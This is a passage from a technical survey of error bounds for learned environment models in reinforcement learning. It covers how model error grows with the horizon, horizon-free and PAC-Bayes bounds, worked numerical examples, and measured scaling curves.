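The horizon now enters through the growth of these constants. Suppose the predicted next state changes by at most $L_f$ per unit change in the state or action, the predicted reward by at most $L_r$, and the policy's action by at most $L_\pi$ per unit change in the state. The factor $\kappa=L_f(1+L_\pi)$ then has the same role as $\lambda_p$ had for the optimal values. The return error grows linearly with $H$ if $\kappa$ is below 1, quadratically if $\kappa=1$, and can grow exponentially if $\kappa$ is above 1.

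Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a discounted version for deterministic dynamics that gives reward and transition errors separate coefficients. If $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$, then

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest errors at any state and action, as in the analysis by Asadi and colleagues that this lemma extends.

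For the cart, with $L_f=0.9$, $L_r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a policy that always takes the same action, the coefficients are 10 for the reward error and 47 for the transition error. A position error of 0.001 therefore changes the return by at most 0.047. If the action changes by 0.2 per metre, the second coefficient rises to 386. The condition fails at 0.3 per metre, even though two copies of the cart would still get closer at every step. The lemma uses one constant for states and actions, which overstates the cart's sensitivity to its action by a factor of nine. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where the condition fails.

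Separate coefficients for transition and reward error help a designer decide which data to collect. Suppose both errors fall in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, with equal constants. For a fixed budget, the bound for the fixed-action cart is then lowest with 2.8 transition samples per reward sample if they cost the same, and with 13 if a reward sample costs ten times as much. This ratio depends on the Lipschitz constants, so a loose one shifts the budget towards transitions.

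### Planning towards a single goal

The horizon factor also shrinks when only the end of an episode counts. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict a learned representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. The agent then plans $T$ actions whose predicted final representation is close to that of a goal. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, define the planning regret as the shortfall in the probability of reaching the goal, and bound its average by

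$$2\,c\,T\,\sqrt{\max_a R(a)},$$

where $R(a)$ is the risk of the trained model for action $a$. The constant $c$ is the square root of the largest ratio between the probability of a goal observation and that of a starting observation.

The growth is linear in $T$ because the agent can gain at most 1 in total. The simulation lemma gives the same result in this case, since $\hat V_{h+1}$ never exceeds 1 and the factor $H-h$ disappears. In this analysis, the sampling part of the risk falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so its contribution to the regret, which depends on the square root of the risk, falls like $n^{-1/4}$. Doubling the plan's length therefore takes 16 times as much data to keep that contribution the same.

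For plans of more than one step, the theorem requires deterministic transitions. Its finite-sample version has an additive constant of at least 1. Regret cannot exceed 1, so that version is uninformative as stated. The claim of linear growth with the horizon therefore depends on the theorem about the model's true risk.

### Likelihood and adversarial model learning

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, ask whether a different training loss could remove a horizon factor. They treat the environment as an agent whose "actions" are next states, so methods for imitating an expert can also learn a model. These methods include maximum likelihood and adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated transitions from recorded ones, while the model learns to produce transitions that the discriminator classifies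 as recorded.

With rewards of absolute value at most 1, they bound the return error of a policy that stays close to the data-collecting one by

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}+\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{2\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{JS}}}+\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

for likelihood and adversarial learning respectively. The policies' KL divergence is at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in every state, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the model's average one-step divergence. The adversarial error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of KL, between the transitions that the data-collecting policy produces in reality and in the model.

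The first term is linear in the effective horizon for adversarial learning and quadratic for likelihood, but the two methods measure error differently. In an endless version of the absorbing chain, with a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma=0.999$, a learned model that drops out of the chain with probability 0.001 at each step has a one-step KL divergence of only 0.001. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22, because the simulated agent spends half of its discounted time in the absorbing state, which the real agent never enters. The adversarial loss therefore already includes the accumulated error that the likelihood bound adds through its horizon factor. The adversarial bound is still smaller here, at about 1,300 compared with 45,000, but both exceed the largest possible return of 1,000, and the actual error is 500.

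In experiments on three simulated robots, with 20 recorded trajectories each and $\gamma=0.999$, the adversarial models predicted the return of the data-collecting policy more accurately on all three. This is the easiest case for the method, because $\epsilon_\pi$ is zero. When a planner moves to a different policy, the second term adds to the error bound, and that term is quadratic in the horizon for both methods. Xu and colleagues also assume that training reduces the divergence, but a real discriminator has limited capacity and may miss differences that affect the reward.

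### Return error by horizon and number of episodes

Multiplying the simulation lemma's horizon factor by a one-step error rate gives a bound on the error in the return. The table lists these bounds for a realisable class and a policy that the data cover, leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage coefficients. The Lipschitz rows use the smoothing rate for $d$ dimensions and assume evenly spread data, a fixed policy and $\kappa=1$. The last column shows the factor by which the number of episodes must grow when $H$ doubles to keep the error at the same share of the largest possible return, assuming $d=2$ for the Lipschitz rows.

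| Model class | Kernel | Transitions counted | Return error | Episodes when $H$ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | One per step | $N$ | $H^2N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Parametric | Shared | $N$ | $H^2N^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Parametric | Shared | $NH$ | $H^{3/2}N^{-1/2}$ | 2 times |
| Lipschitz | Either | $N$ | $H^2N^{-1/(d+2)}$ | 16 times |
| Lipschitz | Shared | $NH$ | $H^{2-1/(d+2)}N^{-1/(d+2)}$ | 8 times |

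Sharing a kernel across steps helps only if all $NH$ transitions count towards the sample size, which requires mixing or one of the other conditions for correlated data. If each step has its own kernel, there are only $N$ transitions for estimating each one, however fast the process mixes. In the Lipschitz rows, $\kappa<1$ would remove one factor of $H$.

The parametric rows rely on the maximum-likelihood theorem. With only a bounded loss and a KL divergence gap of order $1/\sqrt N$, Pinsker's inequality gives a one-step error of order $N^{-1/4}$, and the first row becomes $H^2N^{-1/4}$. If the model class is misspecified and its best model has a total variation error of 0.1 at every step, the bound for 20 steps stays at 19 out of a possible 20, however large $N$ is.

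### Whole trajectories as single observations

In the absorbing chain, a one-step error of $\epsilon$ can cause a return error of $H^2\epsilon/2$, but a learner would not necessarily choose a model with that error. Suppose the real agent completes 2,000 episodes of 20 steps, or 40,000 transitions, without dropping out of the chain. These data are more than 20,000 times less likely under a model with a dropout probability above 0.00025 than under the true dynamics. Any model that remains plausible therefore has a return error of at most 0.05. For $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, this limit is of order $H/N$. It grows linearly with $H$ rather than quadratically because fewer episodes are needed to detect the mistake when each episode is longer.

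*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) develops this idea for imitation learning. The usual analysis of a learner that copies an expert's actions first bounds the average error per action by about $\log|\Pi|/N$ for a class $\Pi$ of policies, then multiplies by the horizon and by the range $R$ of the total reward. Each step is tight by itself, but the combined bound is too pessimistic for log loss when the same policy class is used at all time steps. The lost reward depends on the chance that an episode contains any mistake, and maximum likelihood controls that chance directly.

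The same argument applies to models, with the environment's next state in place of the expert's action. Suppose the environment is deterministic apart from its initial state, and a deterministic model correctly predicts every transition in $N$ independent episodes of one policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that a new episode contains a transition the model gets wrong is at most $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/N$. This bound is 0.005 for 1,000 models, 2,000 episodes and 95% confidence. The real and simulated episodes are identical until the model's first error, so the predicted return is wrong by at most $0.005R$ for any horizon.

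For stochastic environments, Shekhtman and colleagues treat each trajectory as a single observation. The maximum-likelihood theorem then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between real and simulated trajectories by $2\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/N$, and the return error is at most $R$ times the square root of that bound. In the same example, the error bound is $0.10R$, again for any horizon. With 20 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this equals 2.0, while a step-by-step bound would exceed the maximum possible error of 20.

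The bound depends on the horizon again if the model has a separate kernel for each step. With 1,000 candidates per step, the class has $1{,}000^H$ members, so $\log|\mathcal M|$ grows in proportion to $H$. For 20 steps, this raises the bound from $0.10R$ to $0.38R$.

Foster and colleagues ran experiments that agree with the theory for shared parameters. They trained imitators on episodes of different lengths for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and scaled the rewards so that the range of total reward did not depend on the horizon. For a given number of expert trajectories, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the horizon, and in the Atari game it fell slightly.

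### Keeping state-action coverage

The trajectory argument covers policies like those that collected the data. Extending it to a new policy would require comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories, which multiplies the ratio of action probabilities over all $H$ steps. If the data come from random choices between two actions and the new policy is deterministic, this product is always $2^H$. Jiang points out that the state-action coverage coefficient can be much smaller.

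*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the product by working with individual steps. It assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, but even then the simulation lemma adds up $H$ total variation errors. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001. The Hellinger distances add up to 1, the full range of the return, but the squared distances add up to only 0.01.

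They therefore replace total variation with the bound that combines variance and Hellinger distance. Up to constants, it limits the error at step $h$ to $\sqrt{v_h\,\mathrm{Hel}_h^2}+\mathrm{Hel}_h^2$, where $v_h$ is the variance of the next state's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors over an episode add up to at most

$$\sqrt{\Big(\sum_h v_h\Big)\Big(\sum_h \mathrm{Hel}_h^2\Big)}+\sum_h \mathrm{Hel}_h^2 .$$

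As with the variance-based exploration bonus, the variances sum to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most 1/4 here, so the error in the example is of order 0.06. The maximum-likelihood bound on the summed squared distances over all $NH$ recorded transitions has no factor of $H$ either. The proof first produces variances of the model's values rather than of the real values, so Wang and colleagues bound the difference through a recursion over its higher moments.

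For a fixed dataset and a cautious planner, which picks the policy with the best worst-case return among the plausible models, the shortfall relative to a policy $\pi'$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi')\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{C\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(\pi')$ is the variance of the policy's total reward and $C$ is a coverage coefficient. The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound, even in a logarithm. If an agent explores with the optimistic algorithm of Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, its regret grows only logarithmically with $H$, and also only logarithmically with $N$ when transitions are deterministic.

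The bounds assume that all steps share one transition kernel, that the model class contains the truth and is either finite or has a manageable bracketing number, and that the agent knows the rewards. For exploration, the class must also have a small eluder dimension. The coefficient $C$ compares each model's error under $\pi'$ with its error on the states actually recorded. The more usual definition uses the expected error under a fixed data-collecting policy, but the horizon-free proof fails with that definition, and Wang and colleagues leave that case open. Their bound for tabular models also has a second term of order $S^3A^2$ in the total regret. For 100 states and 4 actions, this term is 16 million before constants and logarithms, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has run far more than 16 million episodes.

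### Lower bounds that remain

If each of the $H$ rewards can be as large as 1, the horizon-free bound becomes $H/\sqrt N$ after rescaling. No method can improve on this in general. Suppose the first transition leads with probability about 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise to a state that gives none. Only the first transition in each of the $N$ trajectories provides information about this probability. With 2,000 trajectories, the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.011, so the predicted return over 20 steps has a standard error of 0.21, which doubles when the horizon doubles. Foster and colleagues prove a corresponding result for imitating experts who act at random, showing that in the worst case the number of trajectories needed for a fixed error grows with the square of the horizon.

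Longer trajectories do not always help either. Foster and colleagues show that the $1/N$ rate for the average error per action is tight even for a class of two policies, for the same reason as in the locked rooms.

When each step has its own transition kernel, error can grow quadratically with the horizon $H$, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose each step has its own hazard, which would occur in one episode in $N$ and end all later rewards. After $N$ episodes, the probability that the agent has missed any given hazard is 0.37. A model that ignores the missed hazards then overestimates the return by about $0.18H^2/N$ on average.

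## How tight the bounds are in practice

Most of the bounds so far are rates, which leave out constants and logarithms. With actual numbers, they can exceed the largest possible error, even for a small environment.

### A worked calculation

Our example environment has 10 states, 2 actions, known rewards between 0 and 1, and episodes of 20 steps that all share one transition kernel. Each of the 20 state-action pairs has 10 next-state probabilities that sum to 1, so the kernel has 20 × 9 = 180 free parameters. The maximum-likelihood theorem applies only to finite model classes, so we allow each parameter about $NH$ values, which gives $\log|\mathcal M|=180\log(NH)$. A fixed policy collects $N$ episodes, and the model fitted to them predicts that policy's return.

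With 10,000 episodes there are 200,000 transitions, and $\log|\mathcal M|$ is 2,197. At 95% confidence, the theorem in *FLAMBE* limits the total squared total variation to 2 × (2,197 + 3) = 4,400, or 0.022 per transition. The simulation lemma weights the error at step $h$ by $H-h$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the return error is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^{20}(20-h)^2}\;\sqrt{20\times0.022}=\sqrt{2{,}470\times0.44}\approx33.$$

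The return cannot exceed 20, so the bound is useless until it drops below 20, which takes about 30,000 episodes. It reaches 3.9 after a million episodes and 1 after 17.5 million.

These figures are based on all $NH$ transitions. If only episodes count, each step has $N$ observations, and the bound after a million episodes is 17. A third option is to treat each trajectory as a single observation, as Foster and colleagues do for imitation learning.

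| Argument | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, only episodes count | 148 | 17 |
| Step by step, all transitions count | 33 | 3.9 |
| Whole trajectories | 13 | 1.6 |

The largest factor in these bounds is the square root of the number of parameters, about 13, but the table does have 180 numbers to learn. Among the factors that a better proof can avoid, the largest comes from the horizon. The step-by-step argument multiplies the typical one-step error by 222, which is about 11 times the return's range of 20. This factor of 11 is the whole difference between the first and last rows. The logarithm of $NH$ contributes a factor of about 4. The confidence level has almost no effect, since it adds 3 to 2,197.

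The calculation makes several simplifications, and most of them flatter the bound:

- **A finite grid.** The true kernel need not lie on the grid. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) proves a version for infinite classes, in which the constant in front of the logarithm is 8 instead of 2. With brackets at the resolution that Wang uses, the bounds of 33 and 3.9 become roughly 72 and 8.
- **Counting every transition.** The theorem then covers only the states the agent actually visited, but for a small table this matters little. If every state-action pair has a visitation probability of at least 0.001, then after a million episodes each pair has, with 95% confidence, at least 89% of its expected visits. The bound rises from 3.9 to 4.1.
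- **The worst spread of errors.** Cauchy–Schwarz allows the early steps to have the largest errors. With equal errors at every step, 33 and 3.9 would fall to 28 and 3.3.
- **No change of policy.** A new policy with a coverage coefficient of 10 would multiply the bound by $\sqrt{10}$, which raises 3.9 to 12.

The last simplification makes the problem so easy that the agent does not need a model. After 10,000 episodes, it could average its recorded returns, and by Hoeffding's inequality the true return would be within 0.27 of that average. A model is useful for policies the agent has not yet tried, and the bound is looser for those policies.

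The model's real error would also be much smaller than the bound. If the agent visits all 20 pairs equally often and all next states are equally likely, the typical total variation after 10,000 episodes is about 0.012, compared with the theorem's bound of 0.148.

Guarantees that include exploration can be far looser. The algorithm in *FLAMBE* learns a model that is accurate for every policy, and its sample size grows like $H^{22}A^9$ times further factors, where $A$ is the number of actions. For $H=20$ steps and $A=2$ actions, those two factors alone come to $2\times10^{31}$. The bound is polynomial, which was the goal of the analysis, but it is too large to use for planning an experiment.

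### Networks with more parameters than transitions

The earlier robot network, used in place of the table, has at least 120,000 weights. With $NH$ = 100,000 values per weight, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is 1.4 million. If the network is trained on 5,000 episodes of 20 steps, the theorem bounds the average squared total variation by 27.6, although this quantity cannot exceed 1. The corresponding bound on the return error is about 1,170, when the largest possible error is 20.

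More careful arithmetic would not help, because the one-step bound for $p$ parameters is at least $2p\log(NH)/(NH)$. If $p$ is at least $NH$, this is at least $2\log(NH)$, which exceeds 1 for any sample of two or more transitions. The bound is the same for a network that predicts well and one that has only memorised its data, so counting parameters gives no information about either. For this network, the one-step bound would fall below 1 after 3.6 million transitions and the return bound below 20 after 600 million.

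Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make the same point about language models. Classic complexity measures grow with the number of parameters and often give vacuous bounds. Bounds based on the size of the weights are often vacuous too, because practical networks have large weight matrices.

### A test on 525 configurations

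A bound can also be loose without sampling error. Timor and colleagues measured this for their discounted simulation lemma. Each test used an environment, a policy, and a slightly altered copy of the environment as the model. They calculated the real difference in return and compared it with the bound computed from the true one-step errors and known Lipschitz constants.

The bound held in all 525 configurations. The median bound was about 29 times the real error in the 375 linear-quadratic systems, 286 times in the 150 synthetic environments, and 65 times overall. But in at least one configuration of each type, the real error came within 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the bound by a constant to tighten it would not be safe. In about two thirds of the synthetic environments, the bound was more than 100 times the real error, and in the rest it was less than twice the real error.

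The test used deterministic environments, with altered copies of them in place of trained models. It therefore isolates the looseness that comes from converting one-step error into return error. Estimating the one-step errors from data would add statistical looseness.

A loose bound can also lead to a poor choice of how many transition samples to collect per reward sample. In 30 linear-quadratic systems, the lemma's formula with global Lipschitz constants gave a ratio about 2,000 times too high at the median. Timor and colleagues replaced the global constants with the measured sensitivity of the policy's value to each error. In test cases with simple nonlinear value functions, this gave a ratio within about 5% of the correct one at the median. Measuring that sensitivity requires evaluating the policy in altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

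### Testing on fresh episodes

The complexity term disappears if the agent fixes its model first and then tests it on new episodes. Suppose a fixed policy runs $n$ fresh episodes, and let $\hat L_{\text{fresh}}(M)$ be the model's average loss on them. With each episode's average loss as one observation between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{d^\pi}(M)\;\le\;\hat L_{\text{fresh}}(M)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

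If a model has an average loss of 0.10 on 2,000 fresh episodes and $B=1$, its risk is at most 0.127 at 95% confidence. This bound is the same whether the model has 180 parameters or 8 billion, and however the agent trained it on earlier data. Choosing the best of ten models on the same test episodes raises the bound only to 0.136.

Fresh episodes can also test the predicted return without the simulation lemma. If episodes last 20 steps, the average return over 2,000 of them is within 0.61 of the true return. If the model predicts 12.0 and the average is 11.6, the prediction is off by at most about 1.0.

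However, the certificate covers only one policy. For a new policy with a coverage coefficient of 10, the limit of 0.127 becomes 1.27, so the agent needs fresh episodes from the new policy. An agent that replans 50 times and tests each plan on 2,000 episodes runs 100,000 episodes for testing alone. It can train on these episodes afterwards, but the resulting model needs a new test.

The test can also miss rare errors. A model that is wrong only about the collapsed bridge would pass, and the planner would still choose the bridge. The limit also applies to the raw loss, so some or all of the 0.10 may be noise that no model can predict.

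### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds use the training data itself but replace the size of the class with how much the learner changed its mind. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a probability distribution $\mu$ over models, called the prior. After training it chooses another distribution $\nu$, the posterior, and draws its model from that. For independent episodes and any constant $\kappa>0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

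$$\mathbb E_{M\sim\nu}[L(M)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{M\sim\nu}[\hat L(M)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa}+\frac{\kappa B^2}{8N}.$$

If the prior is uniform over 1,000 models and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the KL divergence is $\log 1{,}000$. Choosing the best $\kappa$ then gives the finite-class bound again.

For a network, suppose the prior and posterior are both Gaussian with standard deviation 0.05 in every weight, and training moves the centre by a total distance of 1. The KL divergence is then $1/(2\times0.05^2)=200$, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. With 2,000 episodes and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap is 0.23. But the network must still predict well with random noise added to every weight, and reducing the posterior's noise increases the divergence.

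Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, apply this idea to policies. Their theorem limits how far a policy's expected discounted return can fall below its estimate from $N$ recorded episodes. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the shortfall is at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{N(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)},$$

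where $\nu$ and $\mu$ are now distributions over policies and $\tau$ is the mixing time. The estimate reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. Large weights make the estimate unstable, so they clip them, which can only lower the certified return because rewards are never negative.

For 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, $\gamma=0.99$ and a divergence of 10, the shortfall is 0.8 if $\tau=1$, 8 if $\tau=100$ and 26 if $\tau=1{,}000$. The largest possible return is 100, so all three are informative. The required sample size grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ here, compared with $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ for earlier PAC-Bayes bounds.

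Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into the training of four simulated robots. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collects new episodes, updates the posterior and recalculates the certificate. It also gradually moves the prior towards the current policy, which keeps the divergence small. On a running robot, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as the policy improved. Returns were competitive with those of the standard algorithm on which the method is based.

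The certificates depend on an estimate of the mixing time $\tau$, which Zitouni and colleagues derive from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. If the estimate is too low, the bound will be tighter than is justified. To guard against this, they check several signals and keep the highest estimate so far. On the running robot, the certificate remained meaningful even with $\tau$ set to 1,000. However, the estimate itself has no guarantee. In one of the locked rooms, successive rewards look independent, so an estimate from a single episode would put $\tau$ near 1 even though the process never mixes.

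Zhu, Alur and Kang do not need a mixing time, because their data are independent questions. They fine-tune a language model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. A change to the model that takes $C$ bits to write down gets a prior probability of about $2^{-C}$, so the penalty in the bound depends on $C$. The original model adds nothing to the penalty, provided it was fixed without using the training questions.

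To keep $C$ small, they first train a large adjustment without regard to its length. They then teach a second copy of the model to imitate the first, using only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and round each number to one of five values. The result for mathematics takes 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training questions, the penalty for choosing this adjustment after seeing the data is about 0.077:

$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}726\log2+2\log7{,}726+\log(3/0.05)}{2\times456{,}285}}\approx0.077.$$

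Random variation in the model's answers and testing on a subsample add about 0.03. Across four subjects, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. The small, compressed adjustments kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the large ones. An ordinary adjustment to the same model, without the extreme compression, gave only vacuous bounds.

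### From policies to environment models

Both of these results certify a policy's performance but do not bound the error of a learned transition kernel or reward function. A policy can achieve a certified return without any model, and a model can be wrong about situations that never arise under the certified policy.

The compression argument would carry over with few changes. An environment model's loss on a recorded transition would replace the reward for an answer, and episodes would replace questions. The proof combines Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound that gives simpler models a larger share of the failure probability. For a bounded loss, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality can replace Hoeffding's, so the bound would hold even if the agent changed its policy between episodes. The closest existing example is earlier work on language-model pre-training, which bounds the log loss of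 smoothed predictions.

The amount of data required would be the main obstacle. A model that takes 7,726 bits to describe needs about 269,000 episodes for a gap of 0.1, far more than most robots can collect. A designer could start from a model trained on other data and describe only the correction to it. With a 1,000-bit correction and 10,000 episodes, the gap would be 0.19.

The approach of Zitouni and colleagues would become simpler in one respect. A model can be scored on recorded transitions whatever policy produced them, so the estimate of its loss needs no reweighting. If the process mixes, all transitions would count, and the gap would be about

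$$B\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\mu)+\log(\sqrt2/\delta)\big)}{NH}}.$$

In the Gaussian example with 2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and $\tau=100$, this is 0.10 instead of 0.23. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) cites related work on linear systems and on partially known random dynamics, which are closer to environment models than policies are. But coverage is still needed when the agent plans a new policy, and the horizon factor in the return remains.

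### Measured error curves

Researchers can also fit a curve to how a model's error on held-out data falls as the training set grows. The curve forecasts the error without guaranteeing it, but it shows whether the theoretical rates are realistic.

Timor and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an environment with 12-dimensional states, which was itself a random network. They used between 2,000 and 200,000 independent transitions and repeated the experiment 100 times at each size. The squared error fell as $n^{-0.96}$ for rewards and $n^{-0.11}$ for next states, where $n$ is the number of transitions. A hundred times more data reduced the reward error by about 99% but the next-state error by only about 40%.

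For a correct parametric model, theory predicts an exponent of about 1, which matches the exponent for rewards. Timor and colleagues suggest that next states are harder to predict because they have 12 coordinates and a reward has one. Misspecification may also contribute, because the environment passes its next state through a function that keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1, and the learned network lacks this final step. The network's error may therefore level off above zero, which would look like a small exponent. In 30 linear-quadratic systems, where a simple model is correct, the exponents for rewards and next states were both between 0.97 and 1.08.

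Large models also have smooth error curves. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) studied networks that predict the state of the atmosphere, which is like learning an environment model without actions. The error followed a power law in the amount of data, and the exponent differed between models. Doubling the data from 15 to 30 terabytes lowered the curve of error against model size without changing its slope. For one of the five models, larger networks helped only when the dataset was big enough.

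For robots, *RoboJEPA* (2026) measured the prediction error of world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on two collections of robot data, DROID and RoboCasa. A curve fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger ones to within 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa. An ordinary power law missed by two to three times as much, because the exponent changes with scale. The curve relates error to training compute, which combines model size and training length, so it does not show how much each additional episode reduces the error.

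Parameter-counting bounds are loosest for larger networks. The measured errors of these networks are much more informative, but only for data like the test data. They don't show how accurate the model is when a planner leads the robot into unfamiliar states.
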